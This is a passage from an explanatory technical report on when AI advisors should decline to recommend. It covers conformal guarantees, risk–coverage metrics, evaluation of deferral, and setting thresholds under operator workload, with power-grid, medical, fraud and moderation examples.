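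Suppose a method guaranteed that, for every case, its set would contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, whatever the relation between inputs and outcomes. It would have to include "act" at least 90% of the time and "wait" at least 90% of the time, because either could be correct. Each could be missing at most 10% of the time, so the set would contain both at least 80% of the time. An advisor that recommends only when the set contains one answer would have to decline at least 80% of the time, even on an easy problem. The method could meet the guarantee without looking at any data, by returning both answers 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

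Useful guarantees for individual cases need an extra assumption, for example that cases with similar loads and temperatures have similar outcomes. That may be reasonable for a power line in normal weather, but the calibration data can't confirm it for every combination of load and temperature. A controller therefore shouldn't read "90%" on a prediction set as the probability that the set contains the true outcome for the case on the screen.

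### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when new cases come from different conditions than the calibration cases. Suppose the grid advisor's sets contain the true answer in 95% of ordinary cases and 70% of storm cases. If storms are 20% of cases, the average is 90%. If storms become half of all cases, the average falls to 82.5%, even though the advisor performs as before in each kind of weather.

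Salem and colleagues produced a similar effect by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and then testing on a set in which half were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials. A separate threshold for each difficulty level, without the hierarchy, reduced this to 0%. When another model's scores defined the difficulty levels, the figures were 31% and 2%, so the failure wasn't just a result of grouping questions by Qwen's own confidence.

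The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask Qwen for explicit reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, about twice the limit. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. An advisor's supplier could cause such a failure with a routine software update. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore warns readers not to quote its certified risk bounds without stating the exchangeability assumption.

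Mehrtens and colleagues found the same weakness in a system that looks for tumours in tissue images. Its guarantee held for images like those used in calibration but failed on images from other clinics. It also failed when they changed only the proportions of healthy and cancerous tissue. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but each new clinic would need its own labelled images.

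Weighted conformal methods reuse the old data by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If storms rise from 20% to 50% of cases, each storm case should count four times as much as an ordinary one. The guarantee then holds for the new mix, provided the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. The method wouldn't correct for the corroded line described earlier, because the line's inputs look the same as before. Weighting also can't help with a kind of storm that never appears in the records.

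Salem and colleagues' results suggest that new labels usually help more than weighting. They calibrated Llama on a broad set of exam questions and applied it to science questions. Llama answered 29% of the science questions without weighting and 38% with it. Calibrating on 100 labelled science questions raised this to 56%, and calibrating on 500 raised it to 70%. With 25, Llama answered none, because even a perfect record on 25 questions can't support the 10% limit.

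Online conformal methods adjust the cut-off as outcomes arrive. For a 90% target, a simple version raises the cut-off by 0.009 after each miss and lowers it by 0.001 after each success. One miss balances nine successes, so if misses occur in more than one case in ten, the cut-off rises and the sets grow. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the cut-off stays within a narrow range, and its rises and falls must nearly cancel over time. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not.

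The miss rate can take thousands of cases to settle near its target. With these step sizes, it could in the worst case be about 10 percentage points off after 1,000 cases and 1 point off after 10,000. Larger steps adapt faster but make the sets fluctuate more. The average can also be on target even if misses cluster during an ice storm and months of excessive caution follow. It still measures how often sets of any size contain the correct answer, so the error rate among one-answer recommendations can be higher.

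Online methods also need the true answer, including for cases where the advisor declined. A hospital may get it from a later biopsy, but a control room gets it only when the controller waits to see what happens. If the advisor updates only on cases where the answer becomes known, it learns from a selected group, and the long-run guarantee no longer applies to the rest.

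## How is a well-placed refusal measured?

The grid advisor's coverage and selective risk change with the threshold, so one pair of figures is weak evidence of how good its confidence score is. Researchers usually compare confidence scores across all thresholds and then summarize the result in a single number.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to permissive. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For a finite set of cases, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives AURC as the average of the selective risks for the most confident case alone, the top two, and so on up to the full set. Researchers also use AURC as a training target, which a later section covers.

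Suppose an advisor ranks five cases by confidence, and its recommendations prove right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Cases answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average (AURC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, actual order | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.197 |
| Selective risk, best possible order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.13 |

Even the best ordering of cases doesn't bring AURC to zero, because at high coverage the advisor has to answer cases it gets wrong. AURC therefore depends on both the advisor's accuracy and the quality of its ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, points out that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

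Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the best possible AURC, which leaves 0.067 in this example. Relative AURC divides this excess by the difference between the AURC of a random order and the best possible AURC, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. A random order has an expected selective risk of 0.4 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.4, and the relative AURC is 0.067 / 0.27, or about 0.25. The grid advisor's AURC is about 0.037, while a perfect ranking would have 0.005 and a random one 0.1, so its relative AURC is about 0.33.

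### How much a confident error should count

An error at the top of the ranking raises selective risk at every level of coverage, and when the advisor answers only one case, that error makes the risk 100%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives such errors far too much weight, and that it can improve when a system gets worse. Three invented advisors, each with 20 cases, show how:

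| Advisor | Ranks of its errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 20 | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| B | 10 and 11 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| C | 9, 10 and 11 | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.083 |

Advisor C makes more errors than A and has a slightly worse AUROC, yet its AURC is better.

The last column shows the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve, which Traub and colleagues propose as a replacement for AURC. At each threshold, it replaces selective risk with wrong recommendations as a share of all cases, the same quantity that conformal risk control limits. With 20 cases, an error in the top-ranked case counts 20 times as much as one in the bottom-ranked case, compared with 72 times in AURC. Excess AURC has the same weighting problem as AURC, and it still depends on the model's accuracy, although it was meant to remove that dependence.

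Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On one set of photographs, AURC ranked the worse of two systems first because of a few confident errors out of 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring flaws in the test data.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps excess AURC because it focuses on low coverage, where AUGRC gives errors less weight. The two measures ranked the systems in that study similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Each measure seems reasonable for some advisors. If an advisor will answer only 40% of cases, AURC ranks A and C correctly, since A gets one of its eight recommendations wrong and C gets none wrong. At full coverage, C is worse. A designer who knows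 roughly what coverage the advisor will have should compare selective risk at that coverage, because both measures also average over thresholds that nobody would use.

### Precision and recall of refusals

Other measures count refusals at a single threshold. Precision is the share of refusals that withheld a wrong recommendation, and recall is the share of wrong recommendations that the advisor withheld. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, add classification quality, which is the share of all cases where the advisor either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. The grid advisor's results are:

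| Policy | Precision | Recall | Selective risk | Classification quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | – | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Decline below 80% | 30% | 60% | 5% | 82% |
| Decline below 95% | 18% | 90% | 2% | 58% |
| Always decline | 10% | 100% | – | 10% |

A designer can improve any of these figures without making the advisor more useful. An advisor gets perfect recall by declining every case, or perfect precision by declining just one hopeless case a day. Its selective risk falls to zero if it answers only the easiest cases, and as Condessa and colleagues note, the risk stays at zero no matter how many right answers the advisor also withholds.

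Classification quality is harder to inflate by changing the threshold, but it counts withholding a right answer as equally bad as giving a wrong one. Under that assumption, an advisor should decline only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, which is why never declining scores best in the table.

It also rewards bad withheld predictions, as Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) observe in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*. If someone altered the grid advisor so that all 200 of its withheld recommendations were wrong, the controller would notice no difference, but classification quality would rise from 82% to 96% and the precision of refusals from 30% to 100%. The altered advisor would be more dangerous if its refusal mechanism failed and the controller received those recommendations.

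Tests of language models often define these terms differently. In the scheme Wen and colleagues describe, people label in advance which questions deserve a refusal. Suppose a question has an answer but the model would get it wrong. If the model answers, the error lowers its recall. If it declines, as an operator would want, the refusal counts as needless and lowers its precision. Kirichenko and colleagues measured both but focused on recall, because precision was generally high in the models they tested.

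Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest share of cases an advisor can answer while keeping its error rate at or below a target. At a target of 5%, the grid advisor's coverage is 80%. The measure is easy to explain to an operator, but it depends on which cases are in the test. If someone adds 1,000 trivial cases, such as lines at a tenth of their rated load, and the advisor gets them all right, it can answer all 2,000 cases with 100 errors, which meets the 5% target. Its coverage rises to 100%, although it is no better at choosing when to refuse. The figure is also too favourable if the designer picks the threshold after seeing the test answers. The stricter procedure described earlier, which allows for luck, would permit only 50% coverage at the same target.

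### Scoring with penalties

An ordinary exam gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing always pays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

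p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and at t = 95% it loses 19. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam.

The grid advisor's daily scores show how much depends on t:

| Policy | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 800 | 600 | −1,000 |
| Decline below 80% | 720 | 640 | 0 |
| Decline below 95% | 480 | 460 | 300 |
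| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different advisor wins in each column, so a developer who chooses t after seeing the results can also choose the winner. Effective reliability, a measure that Wen and colleagues list, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. It is equivalent to the t = 50% column, so it also favours an advisor that rarely declines.

A penalised score also measures an advisor's overall performance rather than its refusals alone. At t = 75%, an advisor that never declines but is right 92% of the time scores 680 and beats every policy in the table. That ranking is correct for a buyer, but it doesn't show whether either advisor knows when to decline.

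A single value of t treats all errors as equally serious. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but considers this impractical because harm depends on the problem and the user. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attempted it for 15,000 questions in *UtilityBench*. They showed language models four questions at a time, asked which would have the worst consequences if answered wrongly and which the mildest, and used the choices to set a penalty L for each question. People checked a selection. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L, and a needless refusal loses 2. On an answerable question, answering scores at least as well on average as refusing when the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), which is 40% if L is 4 and about 86% if L is 20.

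Under this scoring, more accurate models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall score (0.82 against 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1) because it declined 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the benchmark favors cautious models because half of its questions called for a refusal, and most operators wouldn't ask an advisor that many unanswerable questions.

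### What averages hide

Every measure described so far can improve while the advisor still does poorly on the cases that matter most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to separate normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract, then tested them on images with different resolutions. Accuracy was 68.3% on all images and 85.2% on the 25% with the most confident predictions.

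The researchers attribute the gain mainly to specificity, the share of normal images classified as normal, which rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images detected, rose by a similar amount, from 46.1% to only 61.1%. Another passage of the paper gives slightly different starting figures. The published rates imply that the networks made about 220 errors on the retained images, about 200 of them missed abnormalities. About 18% of the "normal" results were wrong, compared with about 4% of the "abnormal" ones. A doctor who knew only the 85% figure would trust a "normal" result too much.

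In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) tested networks that outline liver tumours on CT scans from other hospitals. They measured risk as 1 minus the Dice score, which is 1 when the outline matches an expert's and 0 when the two don't overlap. The best network's refusals were very well placed, with an AURC of 0.456, close to the 0.436 of a perfect ranking and far from the 0.633 of a random one.

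At 70% coverage, this network declined 35 scans with an average Dice score of 0.01, so almost nothing of value was lost. But the median tumour volume in those scans was 1.9 ml, compared with 27 ml in the scans it kept. In effect, most patients with small tumours no longer got a result, and a hospital that looked only at the retained scans would see the average Dice score rise from 0.37 to 0.52. Kutlu and colleagues conclude that declining makes the problem of small tumours visible, provided someone looks at the declined scans, but doesn't solve it. Much of the benefit was simple to obtain. The network had found no tumour in 22 of the 35 scans, and removing just those raised the average to 0.45.

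Declining can also widen gaps between groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. On a set of sentence pairs, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model declined more.

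That can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. Jones and colleagues give the example of detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed. A stricter threshold removes the model's low-confidence answers about them and keeps its confident errors.

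Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did worse than the imaginary ones for the worst-served group. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any refusals, declining raised accuracy in every group. Such training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and a hospital may not have that information.

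### The missing comparison

Counting wrong recommendations that the advisor withheld isn't enough to show that its refusals helped, because the operator may do no better alone. Take the 200 cases that the grid advisor declines at a threshold of 80%, and suppose the controller is right in 65% of them, independently of the advisor:

| Withheld recommendation | Controller right alone | Controller wrong alone |
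|---|---|---|
| Right (140 cases) | 91 | 49 |
| Wrong (60 cases) | 39 | 21 |

Of the 60 refusals usually counted as well placed, 21 prevent no error, because the controller makes the same mistake without a recommendation. If the controller would have followed every recommendation, the refusals prevent 39 errors and cause 49, a net increase of 10. If the controller would have rejected some of the bad advice, they prevent fewer than 39.

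To fill in this table, an evaluator needs to know what the advisor would have recommended, what the controller did alone, and which action was right. To judge the refusals fully, the evaluator also needs to know what the controller would have done after seeing the recommendation. An ordinary log of a declined case contains only the controller's unaided decision.

With silent logging, the advisor still computes the recommendation it withholds, but stores it where the operator can't see it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that, once the right answers are known, the effect of each deferral is simply +1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise. For the 200 grid cases, the average effect is (39 − 49) / 200, or −5 percentage points. Overall accuracy falls by only 1 point because the other 800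 cases are unaffected, so the usual comparison of total accuracy makes the effect of a refusal look one-fifth as large as it is.

Palomba and colleagues applied this to several deferral systems. On chest X-rays, passing 20% of the images to a human expert raised accuracy on those images by about 21 points. The gain was about 26 points for men but smaller and not statistically significant for women. On photographs of galaxies, where the model was better than the people, deferring more than 30% of the images lowered accuracy.

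Without a log, an evaluator can still compare cases just above and just below the threshold. If the advisor answers at a score of 81% and declines at 79%, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a jump in accuracy between them reflects the refusal. This comparison measures the effect only near the threshold, and it works only if the accuracy of both the model and the person changes smoothly there. The estimate is also noisy when few cases fall near the threshold, and many of the results on real data weren't statistically significant.

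Choe and colleagues prove that if an advisor always declines the same kinds of cases, an outside evaluator who sees only its answers can't work out how accurate it would be if it answered every case, because it could be arbitrarily bad on the ones it declines. The evaluator can estimate this accuracy if the advisor has at least a small random chance of answering each case. For example, if the advisor answers a random one in twenty of the cases it would normally decline, the evaluator can count each of those answers twenty times. Choe and colleagues suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy that requires such random answers.

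### Randomised display

A log can record what the advisor would have said, but measuring how the operator would have reacted requires showing the recommendation in some cases and hiding it in others, at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), using a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to require cash bail. Software calculated a risk-based recommendation in all 1,891 cases, and the judge saw it in about half of them, chosen at random. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and 76% when it was shown. The recommendations influenced the judge slightly but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

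This design also helps when a decision hides the outcome, as cash bail and rerouting power both can. Suppose a control room runs such a trial with 1,000 cases in each group. The controller waits 600 times when the advice is hidden, and 30 of those lines fail. When the advice is shown, the controller waits 650 times and 26 lines fail. Missed failures drop by 4, and correct decisions to wait rise from 570 to 624. Nobody knows how many lines would have held if left alone, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. The 54 extra correct waits therefore mean about 54 fewer false alarms, and total errors fall by about 58. The trial measures the difference between the two groups' error rates, but not either rate itself.

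A designer could test refusals by running the same trial only on declined cases, showing the controller either the usual refusal message or the withheld recommendation. If advice would raise the controller's accuracy from 65% to 70%, the trial would need roughly 1,400 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the right answers become known. At 200 refusals a day, that would take two weeks. The trial would also deliberately show controllers advice that may well be wrong, so it would be safer to start in a simulator.

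Randomising case by case assumes that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on the next. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave clinicians AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, to see how they decided without it. But a clinician who has just seen advice on several patients may decide differently from one who has never seen any. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi show that randomising case by case biases results when people come to rely on advice more, start to ignore it or learn when to trust it. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

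Their alternative randomises people instead of cases. Some always receive advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. Among other effects, this measures how people who are used to advice perform once it stops, compared with people who never had it. Operators briefly lose advice each time an advisor declines, so their accuracy before the advisor arrived may be a poor guide to how they handle its refusals. However, the design can give less precise estimates, which is a serious limitation in a control room with only a dozen controllers.

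## How should the threshold weigh operator workload against missed guidance?

The earlier calculations added a fixed 0.2 to the loss for the extra time a controller spends on each declined case. That works while refusals are rare. Once declined cases arrive faster than the controller can study them, they have to wait, and the loss from each refusal depends on how many came before it.

### The total cost

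The cost of a threshold has three parts:

total cost = E × (errors from wrong advice) + E × (errors from missed guidance) + operator time.

E is the harm done by one error. The first count covers cases where the operator would have been right alone but followed a wrong recommendation. The second covers cases where the advisor declined, the operator was wrong, and a correct recommendation would have prevented the error. Neither count includes cases that the advisor and the operator would both get wrong, because no threshold changes their outcome.

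For the grid advisor, let E be 10 and let each refusal take extra time worth 0.2. The controller follows all advice and is right 85% of the time when deciding alone. The controller's mistakes are independent of the advisor's.

| Policy | Wrong advice | Missed guidance | Operator time | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 850 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Decline below 80% | 340 | 210 | 40 | 590 |
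| Decline below 95% | 85 | 615 | 100 | 800 |

(Each total is 150 lower than the earlier figure for the same policy, because both would be wrong in 15 cases a day.) Operator time looks negligible here only because the 0.2 is based on the assumption that the controller is free whenever a refusal arrives.

### Who sees the other cases?

A grid controller decides every case, so a refusal adds only the time a recommendation would have saved. Suppose a case takes 1 minute with a recommendation and 3 minutes without. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over 24 hours, about 42 arrive each hour, and handling them takes 42 minutes if all have recommendations. Each refusal adds 2 minutes, so the remaining 18 minutes allow about 9 refusals an hour, or 22% of cases. The times per case are invented; a later section gives reading times measured in mammography.

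In other workplaces, people see only the cases the system declines. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Software has to decide nearly all of them alone. Each refusal adds a whole case to a reviewer's workload, and nobody checks the other posts. Such a system makes decisions instead of advising, but its designer faces the same choice of threshold.

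### A limit on refusals works like a price

Suppose the control room can handle only 100 refusals a day. Declining one of the advisor's 200 weakest cases avoids an expected loss of 3 but incurs a loss of 1.7, for a net saving of 1.3. Only half of these cases can be declined, so each refusal also prevents another that would have saved 1.3. Including that forgone saving, the total loss from a refusal is 1.7 + 1.3 = 3.0. Chow's rule then gives a threshold of 70%, which is exactly the score of those 200 cases.

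Economists call the extra 1.3 a shadow price. It is the value of being able to handle one more refusal a day, which a manager can compare with the cost of more staff. If the control room could handle 200 refusals a day, the shadow price would fall to zero, because the advisor's recommendations in the next cases have a 90% chance of being right and aren't worth withholding.

### A queue of declined cases

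Delays become serious well before refusals reach the limit. Suppose one operator sees only declined cases and can study an average of 20 an hour, while the advisor still handles 1,000 cases a day.

| Share declined | Refusals per hour | Average time from refusal to decision | Cases that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 10 | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 36% | 15 | 12 minutes | 29% |
| 43% | 18 | 30 minutes | 61% |

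The average time in minutes from a refusal to the end of the operator's study is 60 / (20 − refusals per hour). If the advisor refuses 43% of cases, a refused case waits an average of 27 minutes before the operator begins a 3-minute study. At 48%, refusals arrive as fast as the operator can study them, and the queue never reaches a stable length.

The formula assumes that refusals arrive independently at a constant average rate and that study times vary widely, following an exponential distribution. It also assumes that the operator takes cases in order of arrival, never rests and never drops one. If every study took exactly 3 minutes, the averages for 10 and 18 refusals an hour would be 4.5 and 16.5 minutes. Real overloads tend to come in bunches, which lengthens the averages. The figures also assume that the rate stays the same for a long time, since a queue that starts empty takes many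 hours to build up to a 30-minute average.

In the grid simulation described earlier, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so the last column matters most. When the advisor declines 43% of cases, most of its refusals lead to decisions that come too late.

Each refusal also delays the cases behind it. At 10 refusals an hour, one extra case spends 6 minutes in the system and adds a total of 6 minutes to the other cases. At 18 an hour, it spends 30 minutes and adds 270. If each minute of delay counts as a loss of 0.01, the delay from an extra refusal adds a loss of 0.12 at the lower rate and 3.00 at the higher one. Adding these to the 1.7 gives thresholds of about 82% and 53%. An advisor that sends 18 cases an hour with a threshold of 83% is therefore declining far too often. Lowering the threshold shortens the queue, which reduces the delay each extra refusal causes, so the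 best threshold is between 53% and 83%.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts should defer when its chance of being right is below 1 − M/c. Here c is the penalty for an error, and M is the penalty for a review plus the expected extra penalty for later cases. This is Chow's rule, except that M rises as the queue grows. In their main experiments, the penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each case in the queue, and the experts finished a review in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the threshold would be 75%. With one, their formula gives a threshold of at most about 69%, even when nobody is waiting. The proof assumes that the experts are always right, so a designer would have to add a penalty for the experts' own errors to M.

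### The 2021 power-grid competition

Marot and colleagues built a limit on the operator's attention into the competition introduced earlier, which drew 100 participants. The agents ran the simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. An opponent disconnected a line about once a day for 2 to 8 hours.

Each alarm to the operator used one unit of an attention budget, which held at most 3 units and recovered at 1.5 units a day. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. The score included no penalty for a needless alarm. Its only drawback was that the agent might be unable to send a later one.

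Alarms made up 30% of the total score and the cost of running the grid made up 70%. A warning earned the full 100 points if it came 35 minutes before the blackout and named the correct area out of three. Earlier or later warnings earned fewer points, down to zero at the edges of the 10-to-60-minute window. The organisers reasoned that a later warning leaves the operator no time to study the problem, while an earlier one isn't selective enough. Avoiding the blackout also earned 100 points, so an agent could never gain by failing on purpose after a good warning, and the organisers saw no sign that the leading agents tried.

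| | Winner (xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner looked up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up relied partly on rules that reacted to any overload and partly on a trained model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate. It used up its alarm budget faster. In one week it warned 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and then had too little budget left for a second alarm. Most of the other missed blackouts came soon after an attack on a major line, and the alarm came only about ten minutes before the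 blackout.

These results are weaker than "5 of 8" suggests. The winner's alarm rate works out to roughly 80 alarms over the whole test, so most didn't precede a blackout. Some of those may still have been reasonable, if the agent was in real difficulty and then recovered. The agents were also poor at locating the trouble. The points awarded for each blackout imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, while guessing among three areas would get three right on average.

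Marot and colleagues then tested simple warning rules on two other agents, over 24 simulated months that neither agent completed. One agent did nothing, and the other used simulation to search for corrective actions. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if another line would then overload.

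| Valid warnings in 24 failures | Agent that does nothing | Agent that takes corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 14 | 10 |
| Second rule | 21 | 13 |

The rules worked worse with the more capable agent because they were based only on the state of the grid, not on what the agent could do about it. If nobody acts, an overload with a line out almost always ends in failure, so a warning is right. The more capable agent fixed many of these overloads, so alarms about them were needless and used up budget. The remaining failures had more complicated causes that the rules were worse at detecting. An advisor in a control room would face the same problem after an upgrade, because a warning rule tuned to the old version would alert the operator to cases the new version can handle.

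Later editions of the contest don't show whether warnings have improved. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the team that placed third in 2021 won in 2022 with a method based on AlphaZero, the game-playing system. But *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, points out that every edition used different data, which makes scores hard to compare between years. The 2021 contest also had no human operators, and alarms had no effect on the simulated grid, so the score measured whether warnings were well timed, not whether they would have prevented a blackout.

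### Fraud review with limited staff

Banks often use software to flag suspicious applications for analysts, who can review only a limited number per shift. To test ways of dividing this work, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulates 50 analysts with different skills and biases reviewing synthetic bank account applications. It limits how many applications each analyst can review in each batch of 250 or 5,000, because a workload that balances over a month can still be impossible on a particular day. Varying the limits, absences and types of analyst gives 300 test scenarios.

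In the simplest method, the system rejects the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores. It sends the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they have no capacity left, and accepts the rest. Staffing therefore sets the threshold between review and acceptance. When fewer analysts are at work, the system accepts applications it would otherwise have sent for review.

The loss counted each missed fraud as about 19 false alarms. In batches of 250, the loss fell from 918 for the model alone to 753 when the analysts could take up to 20% of applications. Raising that limit to 50% reduced it only to 746, a difference within the variation between runs. The loss was 760 when half the analysts were absent at the 20% limit. The shadow price of a review was therefore high at first but close to zero well before the analysts could see half of the applications, and a bank would gain almost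 nothing by hiring more analysts at that point.

A more elaborate method predicted each analyst's errors and chose who should review each case. With the full mix of analysts, its loss was 780 in the same setting, which was worse than random assignment. The researchers suggest the training data had too few fraud cases to estimate the errors well. The method did better with analysts who relied on only a few features and so were easier to predict.

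The cost-sensitive method that Alves and colleagues published in 2024 was more successful. It learns from one past decision per case and then assigns a whole batch at once. An invented example shows why that matters. Two analysts can each take one more case:

| | Chance that Ana is right | Chance that Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 95% | 90% |
| Second case | 90% | 60% |

A system that assigns cases one at a time gives the first to Ana, who is slightly better at it, and leaves the second to Ben. Swapping the two cases raises the expected number of right decisions from 1.55 to 1.80.

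The method did significantly better than its main alternative in five of the six combinations of costs and alert rates mentioned earlier, each tested in 25 variations. The result for the sixth was inconclusive. With the researchers' central estimate of costs and the lower alert rate, the method's loss per 100 alerts was 3.4, compared with 4.0 for random assignment and 4.6 for the model alone. With the lowest false-alarm cost and the same alert rate, its loss was about the same as that of random assignment (0.79 against 0.80).

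These tests fixed in advance how many cases each analyst and the model would handle, so the gains come from choosing who reviews which case. The tests do not determine how many cases the system should decline.

### Content moderation with a changing queue

Lykouris and Weng let the number of refusals change from moment to moment. In their model, software immediately keeps or removes each new post and can also send it to a queue for human review. The model assumes that reviewers are always right and can reverse the software's decision. A delayed review still prevents whatever harm remains in the post's lifetime, but a review after that lifetime is pointless.

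Their rule sends a post for review when

weight × expected harm per period × lifetime ≥ number of similar posts already in the queue.

The expected harm is the average damage done if nobody checks the software's decision. It is highest when the software can't reliably classify a post as harmful or harmless. The rule uses the queue length to estimate how scarce reviewers' time is, so it needs no forecast of staffing or incoming posts.

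In the paper's simulation, one kind of post was slightly harmful on average and the other was mostly harmless. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the paper's default weight, the left side of the rule is about 5.5 for the first kind and 1.3 for the second. The system therefore sends a slightly harmful post for review if at most five of its kind are in the queue, but sends a mostly harmless post only if there is at most one of its kind.

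The simulation ran for 500,000 periods, in a repeating cycle of 4,000 periods with nine reviewers and 1,000 with two. An average of 0.6 posts arrived per period, while nine reviewers could finish 0.45 and two could finish 0.1. The researchers measured each policy's loss against an ideal schedule in which reviews within capacity take no time. The queue-based rule stayed close to the ideal throughout. Policies that reviewed everything, nothing or one fixed kind of post did much worse, and the gap grew roughly in proportion to the lifetime of a post.

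One of the poorly performing methods based its refusals on known staffing and arrival rates for every period, but did not take the actual queue into account. It probably failed because it used all of the reviewers' expected capacity. If an operator who can study 20 cases an hour is sent 20 an hour, any random bunching creates a backlog that the plan never clears. A timetable of thresholds, stricter by day and looser at night, would have the same weakness unless it left the operator some spare capacity.

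### Fixed, load-dependent or per-operator thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest for an operator to understand, because a recommendation means the same thing at any time of day. A guarantee based on held-out cases also applies directly, since the designer tested that threshold. Its weakness is that it doesn't adjust when the queue grows and delays lengthen.

Lowering the threshold as the queue grows keeps the delay under control, but it also lowers the standard for advice at the busiest times, which in a control room are often the most dangerous. During a storm, the controller would receive weaker recommendations and have less time to check them.

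Whether that makes the grid less safe depends on what happens to the cases the advisor would otherwise decline. Suppose a long storm brings 18 cases an hour in which the advisor has a 70% chance of being right and the controller, with time to study them, would be right 85% of the time. A case left undecided for 15 minutes has the same result as a decision to wait, which is wrong in 40% of these cases. With a fixed threshold of 83%, the advisor declines all 18, most decisions come too late, and about 5.4 an hour are wrong. If the advisor instead answers 8 of the cases and declines 10, the queue moves quickly and about 4.1 decisions an hour are wrong, 2.4 of them because of bad advice.

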